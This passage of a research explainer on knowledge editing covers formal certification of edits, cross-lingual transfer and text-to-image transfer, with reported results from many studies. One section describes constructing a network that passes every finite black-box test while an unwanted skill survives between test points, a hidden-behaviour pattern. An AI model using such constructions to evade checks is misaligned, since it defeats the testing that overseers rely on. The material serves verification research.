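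Their exact method uses Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic conditions, to search the region for an input that breaks the claim about the edited network. Each ReLU is treated as two cases, on and off. The claim is false at any such input Z3 finds, and holds throughout the region if Z3 proves that none exists.

The certified radius measures how far the region can expand in every direction before the claim fails. For example, the output $\text{ReLU}(0.5-x)$ is positive for every $x$ from 0 to 0.2. It stays positive if the region grows by any amount less than 0.3, so the radius is 0.3. The program finds the radius by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Finding it to within 0.001 in a range from 0 to 1 takes at most 12 queries.

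Transformers are harder because the proof also has to cover every possible sequence of tokens. Uddin and colleagues found that listing the sequences took too long at every size they tried. They instead let each position hold any weighted mixture of the token vectors. This region includes many inputs that match no text, but it also includes every real sequence, so a proof for the whole region covers them all.

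The exact solver can't handle softmax, which attention uses to weight tokens, or LayerNorm, which rescales vectors. For a standard transformer with both, Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output from the limits on its input. If the upper limit on skill A's final output is below zero, the skill is gone throughout the region. The limits are usually wider than the output's true range, so the method can fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses bound propagation during the repair to make a classifier give the same decision throughout each of several sets of inputs.

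| Network | Method | Dimensions that vary | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact | 2 | At least 0.6 | 0.0961 |
| Simplified transformer, 8 wide | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 64 wide, 2 layers | Bound propagation | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The preservation radius in the first row is close to its upper limit of 0.1, the distance between the start of the region at 0.6 and skill B's threshold at 0.5. In the simplified transformer, the edit switched off an attention head and three feed-forward units. It kept skill B intact but made it more fragile, reducing its radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125.

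In the standard transformer, attacks broke the removal claim at a distance of 0.03 and the preservation claims at 0.05 and 0.1. The true radii therefore lie between the certified values and these distances. Uddin and colleagues found no separate set of components responsible for skill A in this model, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead of changing weights.

Steering, which adds a constant to units' inputs, was less predictable than switching units off. In a one-layer network, switching off units that don't feed skill B provably leaves that skill unchanged. In a constructed example of steering, a dose of 1 removes skill A, a dose of 2 brings it back, and any dose of 2.5 or more removes it again. In the simplified transformer, no steering dose both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

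These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Uddin and colleagues estimate the rounding error in their models at about $10^{-13}$, and they require the simplified transformer's claims to hold with a margin of $10^{-6}$. They also constructed a claim with no margin. Z3 proved it, but the running program violated it by about $10^{-16}$.

### Why black-box tests can't certify removal

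Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test, which looks only at a model's outputs, can certify that a skill is gone throughout a continuous region. For any finite list of test inputs, they construct an edited network that passes every test but still has the skill somewhere between the test inputs.

The construction uses three ReLUs. Finitely many test points always leave gaps, so choose a gap that contains the interval from $c-w$ to $c+w$ along the first input, and add

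$$\text{tent}(x)=\beta\big[\text{ReLU}(x-c+w)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-c)+\text{ReLU}(x-c-w)\big]$$

to skill A's output. This function is zero up to $c-w$, rises to a peak of $\beta w$ at $c$, falls back to zero at $c+w$ and stays there. Then lower the whole output by half the peak, $\beta w/2$. Once the edit has switched off the main route for skill A, the output is negative at every test point but positive within $w/2$ of $c$. The surviving band can be as narrow as one likes.

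In the demonstration, the band is 0.0006 wide and lies between grid points 0.002 apart. The edited network passed tests at all 40,401 grid points and at 300 random inputs. Z3 proved that skill B was preserved, but it also found an input at which skill A survived.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. If a deterministic procedure approves a properly edited network, adding a tall enough tent between the inputs it tested makes the edit bad. The new network gives the same outputs on those inputs, so the procedure runs the same tests and approves it too. Any such procedure that approves at least one edit therefore approves some bad edit.

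This argument doesn't apply to randomized tests, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps between test inputs will be. The grid spacing implies that the region is 0.4 wide, so the band fills 0.15% of it. If the 300 random inputs were drawn uniformly from the region, they had about a 64% chance of missing the band. With 2,000 inputs, the chance would have been about 5%. A narrower band would need more inputs, so random tests can only show that any remaining area of failure is probably small.

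The theorem also doesn't apply to inspecting the weights, but for a different reason. The tent leaves the answers to the tests unchanged, but it adds three units to the network, and Z3 includes them in its calculation. A limit on how steeply the output can change would also help, because each test would then cover a small neighbourhood around it. A reliable limit has to come from the weights or from an assumption about them.

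Similar failures can arise without anyone constructing them. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 networks with four or five inputs and found three edits that passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B, even though skill A survived. They found no such edits in 160 networks with two or three inputs. Two million random samples all missed the regions where skill A survived, so the size of these regions is below 0.00015% of the input space with 95% confidence. A user would be unlikely to hit one by accident, but an attacker could search for it.

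The theorem concerns continuous regions, but prompts are made of discrete tokens. If prompt length is limited, the number of prompts is finite, so someone could in principle test them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test in practice.

### BlockCert's certificates for recorded prompts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies the word "certificate" to much larger models, but in a weaker sense. It makes an explicit copy of each transformer layer, runs the copy and the original on a set of prompts, and records the largest difference. The certificate is a file containing these measurements and digital fingerprints of the weights, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Andric states that the certificate gives no guarantee for other prompts.

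BlockCert also includes a theorem, checked by the proof assistant Lean, about how errors in separate layers add up. If layer $i$'s copy is off by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and no layer $j$ stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L_j$, then

$$\|\hat F(x)-F(x)\|\le\sum_i\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}L_j,$$

where $F$ is the original model and $\hat F$ is the one built from copies. The theorem is sound, but its conditions are hard to establish for a real model. Andric measured the errors only on recorded prompts, and the estimated stretching factors for TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, were between about 160,000 and 600,000 per layer. At that rate, an error of 0.002 in the first layer could grow to tens of millions after only two more layers. The largest error observed in the whole model was about 2.13.

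One experiment edited TinyLlama by shrinking the output of a feed-forward block to 33% of its size. This moved the model's final hidden vector by up to 42.23 on the recorded prompts. According to a simple keyword check, the edited model refused three of 12 harmful requests, up from none. The distance alone is not enough to infer this change in refusals because, as Uddin and colleagues note, an edit can change the output a lot without removing the unwanted skill, or change it only a little and still damage other skills.

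### Two obstacles for language models

The first obstacle is scale. Uddin and colleagues' exact solver took 230 seconds to prove one claim about a transformer with a width of 8 and a single attention head, and it exceeded its five-minute limit at a width of 12. LLaMA-3-8B has a width of 4,096. Bound propagation can handle larger models, but its bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, and TinyLlama's stretching factors show how quickly a worst-case estimate can become useless. BERT classifiers are also easier to verify than chatbots, because a classifier picks one of a few labels while a chatbot can express the same answer in many ways.

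The other obstacle is stating what the proof should cover, and faster solvers would not remove it. The rules for ACAS Xu are ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Uddin and colleagues' skills also have exact definitions, such as whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. But nobody has a formal rule that decides whether a given sentence is within the scope of an edit that makes a model name Andy Burnham as prime minister, or whether a given answer is acceptable.

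A ball around the edit prompt's token vectors is easy to define, but it is the wrong region because it can be too small to contain any rewordings of the prompt. In Uddin and colleagues' standard transformer, replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the input about 324 times as far as the certified radius, so the original prompt is the only text in the ball. To cover more prompts, the region has to be defined to include them, as the token mixtures do for the simplified transformer.

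A more modest option is to write the specification as a finite list of prompts. For example, 100 question templates combined with 20 names for the United Kingdom give 2,000 prompts, and the edited model can be run on all of them. If the model's output is deterministic, this shows how it behaves on every prompt in the list, without a solver. It doesn't cover any wording missing from the list.

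## Does an edit made in one language hold in another?

Someone who edits a chatbot in English will usually want German, Hindi and Chinese speakers to get the new answer too. Whether the edit carries over depends on how a multilingual model stores facts. A popular hypothesis is that the model uses an interlingua, a shared internal form that doesn't depend on the language of the text. If so, "United Kingdom" and "Vereinigtes Königreich" would lead to the same stored fact, and an English edit naming Andy Burnham as prime minister would change the answer in every language.

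An early study, *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), translated zsRE into Chinese, edited models in English or Chinese, and questioned them in the other language. Later work covers more languages and tries to explain why edits fail to transfer.

### English edits tested in five languages

Verma and colleagues used ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to edit Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English, then tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The table shows how often Llama gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on CounterFact.

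| Editor | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| MEMIT | 5.2% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |

ROME and MEMIT often failed in English too, so their scores are poor evidence about transfer. AlphaEdit's edits worked in English and mostly carried over to German, but much less to the other three languages.

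Even those lower scores probably overstate the transfer. As before, a model can pass this test and still write a third answer. It also passes if it ranked the new answer above the old one before the edit, which could easily happen in a language where it had barely learned the fact.

A second measure avoids this last problem by tracking how much the edit changes the natural logarithm of the probability ratio between the new answer and the old one. With AlphaEdit, this rose by an average of 7.86 in English, 4.63 in German, 0.29 in Hindi, 0.18 in Urdu and 0.16 in Chinese. These increases multiply the odds of the new answer against the old by about 2,600 in English and about 1.2 in Chinese.

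AlphaEdit was weak even when the edit was made directly in Hindi, raising the log ratio by only 0.82, so the change of language isn't the only cause. Gemma's results are harder to interpret. English edits with AlphaEdit moved its answers strongly in all five languages, from 6.1 in Chinese to 13.8 in English. But Urdu edits moved English answers by 12.8 and Urdu answers by only 1.9, which doesn't look like the orderly transfer of a fact.

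### Splitting the gap in two

To find out what goes wrong inside the model, Verma and colleagues compared the change that an English edit delivers with the change that a direct edit in the other language would make. Let $k_1$ be the English key for a subject and $k_2$ its German key. An English ROME edit has residual $r_1$ and adds $\alpha r_1$ to the layer's output for $k_2$, where $\alpha$ is the propagation fraction. A direct German edit would have added its own residual, $r_2$. The gap between them is

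$$g=r_2-\alpha r_1.$$

Now split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2=\gamma r_1+r_2^\perp,\qquad \gamma=\frac{r_2\cdot r_1}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

Substituting this gives $g=(\gamma-\alpha)r_1+r_2^\perp$. The two parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem applies, and dividing by $\|r_1\|^2$ gives

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

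The first term is the error that arises when the English edit is too small or too large along its own direction. The second term is the error in the direction itself, which no value of $\alpha$ can change.

For example, suppose the English residual is $(1,0)$ and the German one is $(0.5,\,0.8)$. Then $\gamma=0.5$ and the second term is $0.8^2=0.64$. If 40% of the edit reaches the German key, the total is $0.1^2+0.64=0.65$.

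| Propagation fraction $\alpha$ | Error of size | Error of direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Bringing the German key closer to the English one can reduce the 0.65 gap by at most 0.01. If the two keys were identical, the gap would be as large as if the edit had never reached the German key.

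With ROME at layer 20 of Llama, the average propagation fraction was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and below 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu. The perpendicular part was between 88% and 97% as long as $r_1$ in all four languages. The choice of layer explains only a little of this. When Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts in each language, the perpendicular part was still 77% to 80% as long as $r_1$.

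They conclude that the error of direction is the main barrier to transfer. That error dominates the formula, but it doesn't explain which languages edits transfer to well. The perpendicular part was slightly longer for German than for Hindi (0.91 against 0.90), yet ROME's edits succeeded far more often in German. The propagation fraction fits that difference better.

A large gap also doesn't have to mean a wrong answer, because quite different values might produce the same new answer. Much of the mismatch appears even without a change of language. On 21 facts, the perpendicular part was 0.72 for an English paraphrase and 0.83 for an English sentence that stated the fact in reverse. It was also 0.83 for German, and 0.92 to 1.03 for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese. Across facts and layers, the size of the gap correlated only weakly with how much was lost by editing in English rather than directly in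 the other language (rank correlation 0.11 to 0.22).

### Can English data alone correct the edit?

An editor might try to predict the German residual from the English one and deliver the prediction instead. If $f$ is the correction, the output for the German key changes by $\alpha f(r_1)$. Verma and colleagues prove that for any $f$, the average squared gap satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r_2-\alpha f(r_1)\|^2\ \ge\ \eta\,\text{Var}(r_2),$$

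where $\eta$ is the share of the variation in $r_2$ that $r_1$ and $\alpha$ together cannot predict. The proof rests on a standard result: the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of $r_2$ given $r_1$ and $\alpha$. The right-hand side is the error that even this prediction leaves.

To estimate $\eta$, they trained a linear model, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour predictor on the English residuals. At layer 20, the best of them explained 3.6% of the variation for German and 0.8% for Urdu. If no predictor could do better, $\eta$ would be between 96% and 99%. But a better one might exist, and these three did not use $\alpha$, so the figures don't establish a numerical minimum for $\eta$.

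The theorem also covers only corrections that work from the English residual, not methods that use the German key, the prompt or the identity of the language. The simplest way around this limit is to translate the edit prompt and edit the model in German as well, which produces $r_2$ directly.

### Aligning the languages first

The other option is to change the model before editing it. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 on facts from zsRE in several languages. The training pulled together the hidden vectors for the same fact in different languages and pushed apart those for different facts. It also included next-word prediction on Wikipedia text to preserve the model's general abilities. They then repeated the ROME edits on CounterFact.

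| Language (Llama-3.1-8B) | $\alpha$ before | $\alpha$ after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

The propagation fraction rose sharply in every language, but success rose clearly in only two. Even Urdu's gain of 12.5 points may not come from better transfer, because English success rose by 12.8 points at the same time.

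The gap formula does not predict these changes either. With the average values for Urdu, the total gap grows from about 0.81 to 0.97 even though success improved, while for German the gap shrinks slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, even though success fell.

Alignment made some other edits worse. With AlphaEdit on the same model and layers 16 to 20, success fell by more than six points in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. With ROME on Gemma, success fell in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer. Llama also lost four to eight points in every language on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In Urdu, its accuracy dropped from 45% to 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

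*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trains the model to carry out edits across languages as well as to align its hidden vectors. It reports an average improvement of 8.19% on two multilingual versions of zsRE.

### Editing every language

Many multilingual tests are translations of English datasets, so they contain few facts that matter mainly to speakers of other languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) built *CLM-Bench* from Chinese instead, starting with 1,010 items on subjects such as Chinese history and literature and then adding English versions. They used MEMIT to apply 1,000 of the edits to Llama-3-8B and measured how many tokens of each answer were correct.

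| Language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

English edits seem to transfer better than Chinese ones, but the difference may have nothing to do with editing. Another editor, PMET, scored 42% to 43% on the Chinese questions and about 20% on the English ones, whichever language the edits were in. An unedited model would probably score about the same, though the comparison doesn't include one. If so, MEMIT's edits hardly transferred in either direction.

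Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from Chinese and English edits. Their cosine similarity was only 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Editing both languages together produced almost exactly the sum of the two changes. They see this as evidence against an interlingua, but the low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because, for a single edit, it is the product of two similarities, one between the residuals and one between the parts of the update that recognise the subject. Two similarities of 0.2 would give 0.04. Failed transfer also doesn't rule out a shared store of facts, since the editor may change a different layer from the one where the model looks the fact up.

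Repeating each edit in every language multiplies the number of edits and so increases the damage from sequential editing. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LangEdit, which reduces this damage by extending AlphaEdit's projection. LangEdit recomputes the protected directions before each batch, rather than once as AlphaEdit does, so that they also include the keys of earlier edits in other languages.

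The main test used 2,400 edits to Llama-3-8B, 400 in each of six languages: English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. An edit counted as successful if the new answer was the model's top prediction. The last column shows the average score on four multilingual tests of general ability.

| Editor | Edit prompts | Rewordings | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.0% | 69.3 |
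| MEMIT | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 75.8% | 60.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5% | 77.5% | 66.2 |

LangEdit beats AlphaEdit by a small margin on the edits themselves and by a larger one on general ability. In Qwen2.5-7B, its lead on the edit prompts was only 0.4 points. On Llama, LangEdit takes about a fifth longer than AlphaEdit, at 1,549 seconds per batch of 100 edits.

These scores don't measure transfer, because the model received edits in every language tested. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues asked questions in languages they had left out of the edits. Llama gave the new answer to 30–32% of these questions before editing and 55.9–59.0% after. The edits did transfer, but the experiment covered only English, German, Dutch, French and Spanish, which are related and share an alphabet. It also didn't include AlphaEdit, so it doesn't show whether LangEdit's extra projection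 helped.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

In-context editing avoids the problem of matching keys, because the model reads the new fact along with the question. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024) gave models a fact in English and asked about it in 52 other languages. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On CounterFact, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0 with the fact alone and 73.9 with eight worked examples added.

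Questions that needed a further step of reasoning were harder. On WikiFactDiff, a dataset of real changes, the model scored 72.0 on the edited facts but 14.6 on their consequences, even with eight examples. Those examples matched the kind of question in each test, but real users' questions aren't labelled by kind. The model did worse in languages with non-Latin scripts, partly because it often replied in English.

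An irrelevant fact in the prompt can also mislead the model when the question is unrelated to the edit. Retrieval can help by selecting which fact to include. ReMaKE, an early system from *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023), uses a classifier to decide whether a stored fact and a question in another language are related. *CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter filter. It finds the stored edit closest to the question and adds it to the prompt, with some worked examples in both languages, unless the similarity is below a threshold. When an edit is added, a final prompt makes sure the answer is in the user's language.

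The researchers tested whether edits made in English held in German, French, Japanese and Chinese, counting only exact matches as correct. They paired each edit with ten unrelated questions of the same type. For an edit about the official language of the United Nations, one was about the official language of South Africa.

| Method | Model | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
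| IKE | Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 38.3% | 22.8% |
| ReMaKE | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.0% | 74.3% | 12.8% |
| CLICKER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| IKE | GPT-4o mini | 21.5% | 21.9% | 34.9% |
| ReMaKE | GPT-4o mini | 84.6% | 73.1% | 21.8% |
| CLICKER | GPT-4o mini | 94.5% | 92.1% | 99.3% |

With GPT-4o mini, CLICKER gave the exact new answer to 96.5% of the edit questions in Chinese. AlphaEdit reached only 57.9% under the much looser probability rule, though on a different model and a different Chinese translation of CounterFact. Jiang and colleagues trained CLICKER's filter on other items from the same dataset, including their unrelated questions, so its near-perfect locality is less surprising. Real users' questions will vary more, and the filter's threshold may not suit them as well.

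## Does an edit made in text carry over to images, and the reverse?

Many models now read images as well as text, and some also draw them, so an edit may have to carry over to another medium, not only to another language. Experiments cover three cases. In the first, researchers edit a fact in text and then have the model draw a picture, such as the British prime minister giving a speech. In the second, they also edit in text but test the edit with a question about an image, such as showing a photo of the Union Jack and asking who leads the country with this flag. In the third, the edit itself consists of an image, a question and the right answer, such as a photo of Andy Burnham, "Who is this?" and his name.

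Early methods for editing image generators, from 2023, worked on systems with a separate text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors that the image generator takes as input. TIME changes a model's default for details the prompt leaves open, so that "a pack of roses" produces blue roses. It edits the layers where the generator takes in the prompt vectors. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and can also swap one object for another, so that "apple" produces an avocado. Both methods are designed to change images, so they don't show whether an edit meant to change text output would also change images.

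### Text edits tested by drawing

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniKE, a benchmark that tests whether text edits carry over to images in unified models, which both read and draw. For 964 of its 2,971 edit subjects, the edit changes an object's color, material, shape, size or pattern. For the other 2,007, it changes a relation, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. The drawing prompts never mention the old or the new answer, so if a model draws a blue apple after an edit that made apples blue, the color should come from the edit.

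The researchers applied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET to three models, making the edits in sequence. For two of the models, they had to loosen AlphaEdit's projection because it left too little room for edits. A text edit counted as successful if the model's most probable next token was the first token of the new answer. A large vision model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each image showed what the edit required. In a second test, the edited model first wrote out its stored information about the subject, and the researchers added this text to the image prompt.

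| Model | Editor | Text answer | Picture, direct | States the new fact | Picture, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8% | 8.7% | 43.6% | 24.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| Ovis-U1 | AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 7.4% | 44.5% | 20.7% |
| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9% | 15.2% | 45.5% | 16.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | PMET | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | AlphaEdit | 77.9% | 16.1% | 61.7% | 17.3% |
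| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 12.2% |
| OmniGen2 | PMET | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 11.5% | 58.9% | 17.9% |

Edits score much higher in text than in pictures. On relation edits alone in OmniGen2, AlphaEdit scored about 92% in text, while about 13% of the pictures were right. In BLIP3o-4B, PMET scored 76.3% overall in text and 18.5% in pictures. Gao and colleagues summarise the gap as about 92% against 18.5%, but those two figures come from different models and editors.

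How well an edit carries over from text to images depends partly on whether a picture can show the edited fact. Occupations were the easiest relations to draw because a uniform or a tool can identify them. Edits that changed who created something were among the hardest, despite high text scores, because authorship is rarely visible.

### Four stages of difficulty

Each attribute edit has up to four drawing prompts. In one example, the edit changes the pattern of a peacock's plumage to floral.

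1. The object alone: a peacock against a white backdrop (959 items).
2. A realistic setting: a peacock in a tropical garden (874).
3. A complex scene, in which several things interact (858).
4. A derived product: a scarf inspired by the peacock (837).

The attribute scores behind the main results match whole counts out of 959, so those results seem to cover only the easiest stage.

In the test where the model writes first, Gao and colleagues found that the text score fell by about 70% from the first stage to the second, even though the prompt still named the peacock and its feathers. The score changed little in the third stage, so the change of wording lowered it more than the busier scene did. Picture accuracy fell by 35–40% from the first stage to the later ones.

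The written text declined less, stating the new fact about a tenth less often at the second stage and a quarter less often by the fourth. These losses may be overstated, because Gao and colleagues divided every stage's score by the number of items in the first stage. The second stage has 9% fewer items, which could account for nearly all of its loss.

### Where does the edit get lost?

In all three models, a language model turns the prompt into vectors that guide the image generator. Gao and colleagues propose that this connection is the bottleneck. A text edit only has to make one token more probable than the others, but a picture changes only if the edit noticeably alters the vectors that reach the generator.

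They measured this on 100 PMET edits. They averaged the vectors that reached the generator, giving $a$ for the unedited model and $b$ for the edited one, and calculated

$$d=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Model | Connection to the image generator | $d$, direct | $d$, after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | Fixed projection from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
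| BLIP3o-4B | 64 learned query tokens | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | Text vectors passed on directly | 0.018 | 0.092 |

Measurements on Ovis-U1 suggest that the edit was already weak before it reached the model's projection. The projection keeps only 32–35% of the squared length of the edit's effect, close to the 37.5% expected for a random direction, but it seems to shrink the ordinary signal about as much. With PMET, the edit changed the vectors by 7.8% of their size before the projection. With AlphaEdit, whose edits started out about as large, the change was 7.7% after the projection. OmniGen2 has no such projection, and its pictures were hardly better.

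A simpler explanation is that the editing objective doesn't reward changing the information an image generator gets from the word "peacock", especially when the prompt doesn't ask about the pattern.

Picture accuracy rose for all nine combinations of model and editor when the model wrote the fact down first. The largest gain was 18.6 points, for PMET in Ovis-U1. So in that model, the direct prompt often fails to draw out a fact that the edited weights can supply, and the generator can use the fact once it is written down. This resembles the multi-step questions that a model could answer only after writing out the first step.

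With BLIP3o-4B, by contrast, writing improved the pictures by less than a point under PMET, even though the model stated the new fact in 53.2% of cases. Much of the loss there comes after the model has put the fact into words. A useful control would be to ask the unedited model for "a blue apple" directly, since a generator that can't draw one will fail however good the edit is. The distances in the table also need a control, because adding any paragraph to the prompt, even one without the new fact, would move the average vector.

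The text score checks only one token after the edit prompt, so a model that should answer "Andy Burnham" could pass with "Andy Murray". The picture score depends on one automated judge, and Gao and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. If the judge wrongly passed one in 20 bad pictures, every direct score would rise by more than four points. The main results also don't include unedited models, so some pictures may have passed without any edit.

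Transfer problems may not be limited to text edits. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) edited facts through either understanding or generation, then tested both, and found that outdated knowledge tended to persist.

### Text edits tested by questions about images

A model that answers questions about images has to recognise the subject but doesn't have to draw it. In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 1,324 test items by adding pictures to facts from MQuAKE. One edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson. The test shows the book and asks, "Who is the author of the book in the image?" They also measured stability by asking the same question about a different book, whose author should stay the same. The table gives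 their results for LLaVA-1.5 after single edits.

| Editor | Text question | Image question | Stability with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.3% | 30.7% |
| IKE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.2% |
| MEND | 98.6% | 67.9% | 46.1% |
| SERAC | 90.0% | 26.1% | 14.4% |
| ROME | 97.8% | 30.6% | 57.9% |

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Supplementary Material for Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* that ROME's score fell just as sharply in two other models, from 90.8% to 27.0% in BLIP2-OPT and from 98.4% to 29.8% in MiniGPT-4.

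Stability scores suggest that fine-tuning and IKE don't solve the problem, although they appear to. A model that answers "William Gibson" whenever it is asked who wrote a pictured book will get every edited item right but will be wrong about books he didn't write. Fang and colleagues found that edited models often made this kind of mistake. They don't give stability scores for unedited models, so how much damage each edit did is uncertain.

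ROME has the opposite problem. To answer an image question, the model must first identify the subject and then recall the fact, and a text edit changes only the recall. The question also doesn't contain the book's title, which supplies the key for ROME's edit. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) suggest a related reason that recall fails in general, which is that the model may identify the subject only in layers after those that recall facts about it. The same difficulty arose with the Stonehenge question, which had no image.

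Fang and colleagues tested this account by finding the feed-forward units that contributed most to each answer. ROME's edit transferred in 75.7% of cases when at least 15% of the units behind the image answer also contributed to the text answer, but in only 1.5% when the overlap was 5% or less. Fine-tuning worked more than 99% of the time in both groups, which fits the idea that fine-tuning bypasses the image.

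### Edits made from an image and a question

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misrecognises what the image shows, or because it recognises it correctly but has the wrong fact about it. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats these two errors separately. Most image edits address recognition by training the model to give a new name for a picture, without controlling how it arrives at that name.

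Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, show that changing how a model identifies a person in a photo can also corrupt its answers to text-only questions. For example, if an edit makes the model call the man in a photo of Joe Biden "Donald Trump", the model may also answer "Donald Trump" when asked in text alone for Biden's full name. They measured this confusion and also asked questions about the photo that require a further fact, such as where the person went to university. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5.

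| Editor | New name for the photo | Confusion in text | Old person's facts from the photo | New person's facts from the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 26.1% | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, late layers | 99.4% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning, early layers | 99.5% | 45.1% | 68.8% | 53.4% |
| MEND, late layers | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% |
| MEND, early layers | 98.6% | 59.7% | 92.6% | 43.9% |
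| IKE | 100.0% | 66.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |

An unedited model should almost never give the new name, so the 32.4% in the first row suggests that the scoring gives credit for partial matches. Still, after a MEND edit in the late layers, the model named the new person but supplied the old person's facts as often as before. Wu and colleagues conclude that it still recognised the old person and had only learned a different name for them.

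Editing earlier layers, before the model has identified the person, reduced the confusion by more than a third with MEND and by more than half with fine-tuning. It did much less to remove facts about the original person. Editing only the visual components left text confusion at 26.1%, which was inevitable because text-only questions don't pass through those components.

The edits in that experiment introduced false information. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead corrected real failures to recognise things such as regional dishes and the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. Its benchmark, CulturalBind, has 1,090 concepts and uses a language model to grade answers. The table shows 864 separate edits to Qwen3-VL-8B.

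| Editor | Edited photo | Another photo of the same thing | Unrelated images (locality) | Facts asked with the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100.0% | 70.3% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| MEND | 93.1% | 85.9% | 80.8% | 13.8% |
| WISE, text-based routing | 100.0% | 96.1% | 57.4% | 14.2% |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 6.4% | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| IKE | 96.8% | 96.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |

Several editors carried the new name over to other photos, but none made the model much better at using it to answer questions like those in the last column, such as where people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. In a sample of such questions, editing corrected 35 answers, damaged 21 and left 366 unchanged. The model may not have known many of the facts. Even when the question named the concept in text, the unedited model scored only 39.3% on encyclopedic questions across the benchmark.

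Making edits in sequence gave much worse results. Average scores fell sharply within 50 edits, and after 250 edits made by fine-tuning the last layer, both Qwen models scored nearly zero.

### Other photos and other backgrounds

*Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) defines a robust edit as one that gives the new answer for every image-question pair with the same meaning. Experiments can only sample a few of these pairs.

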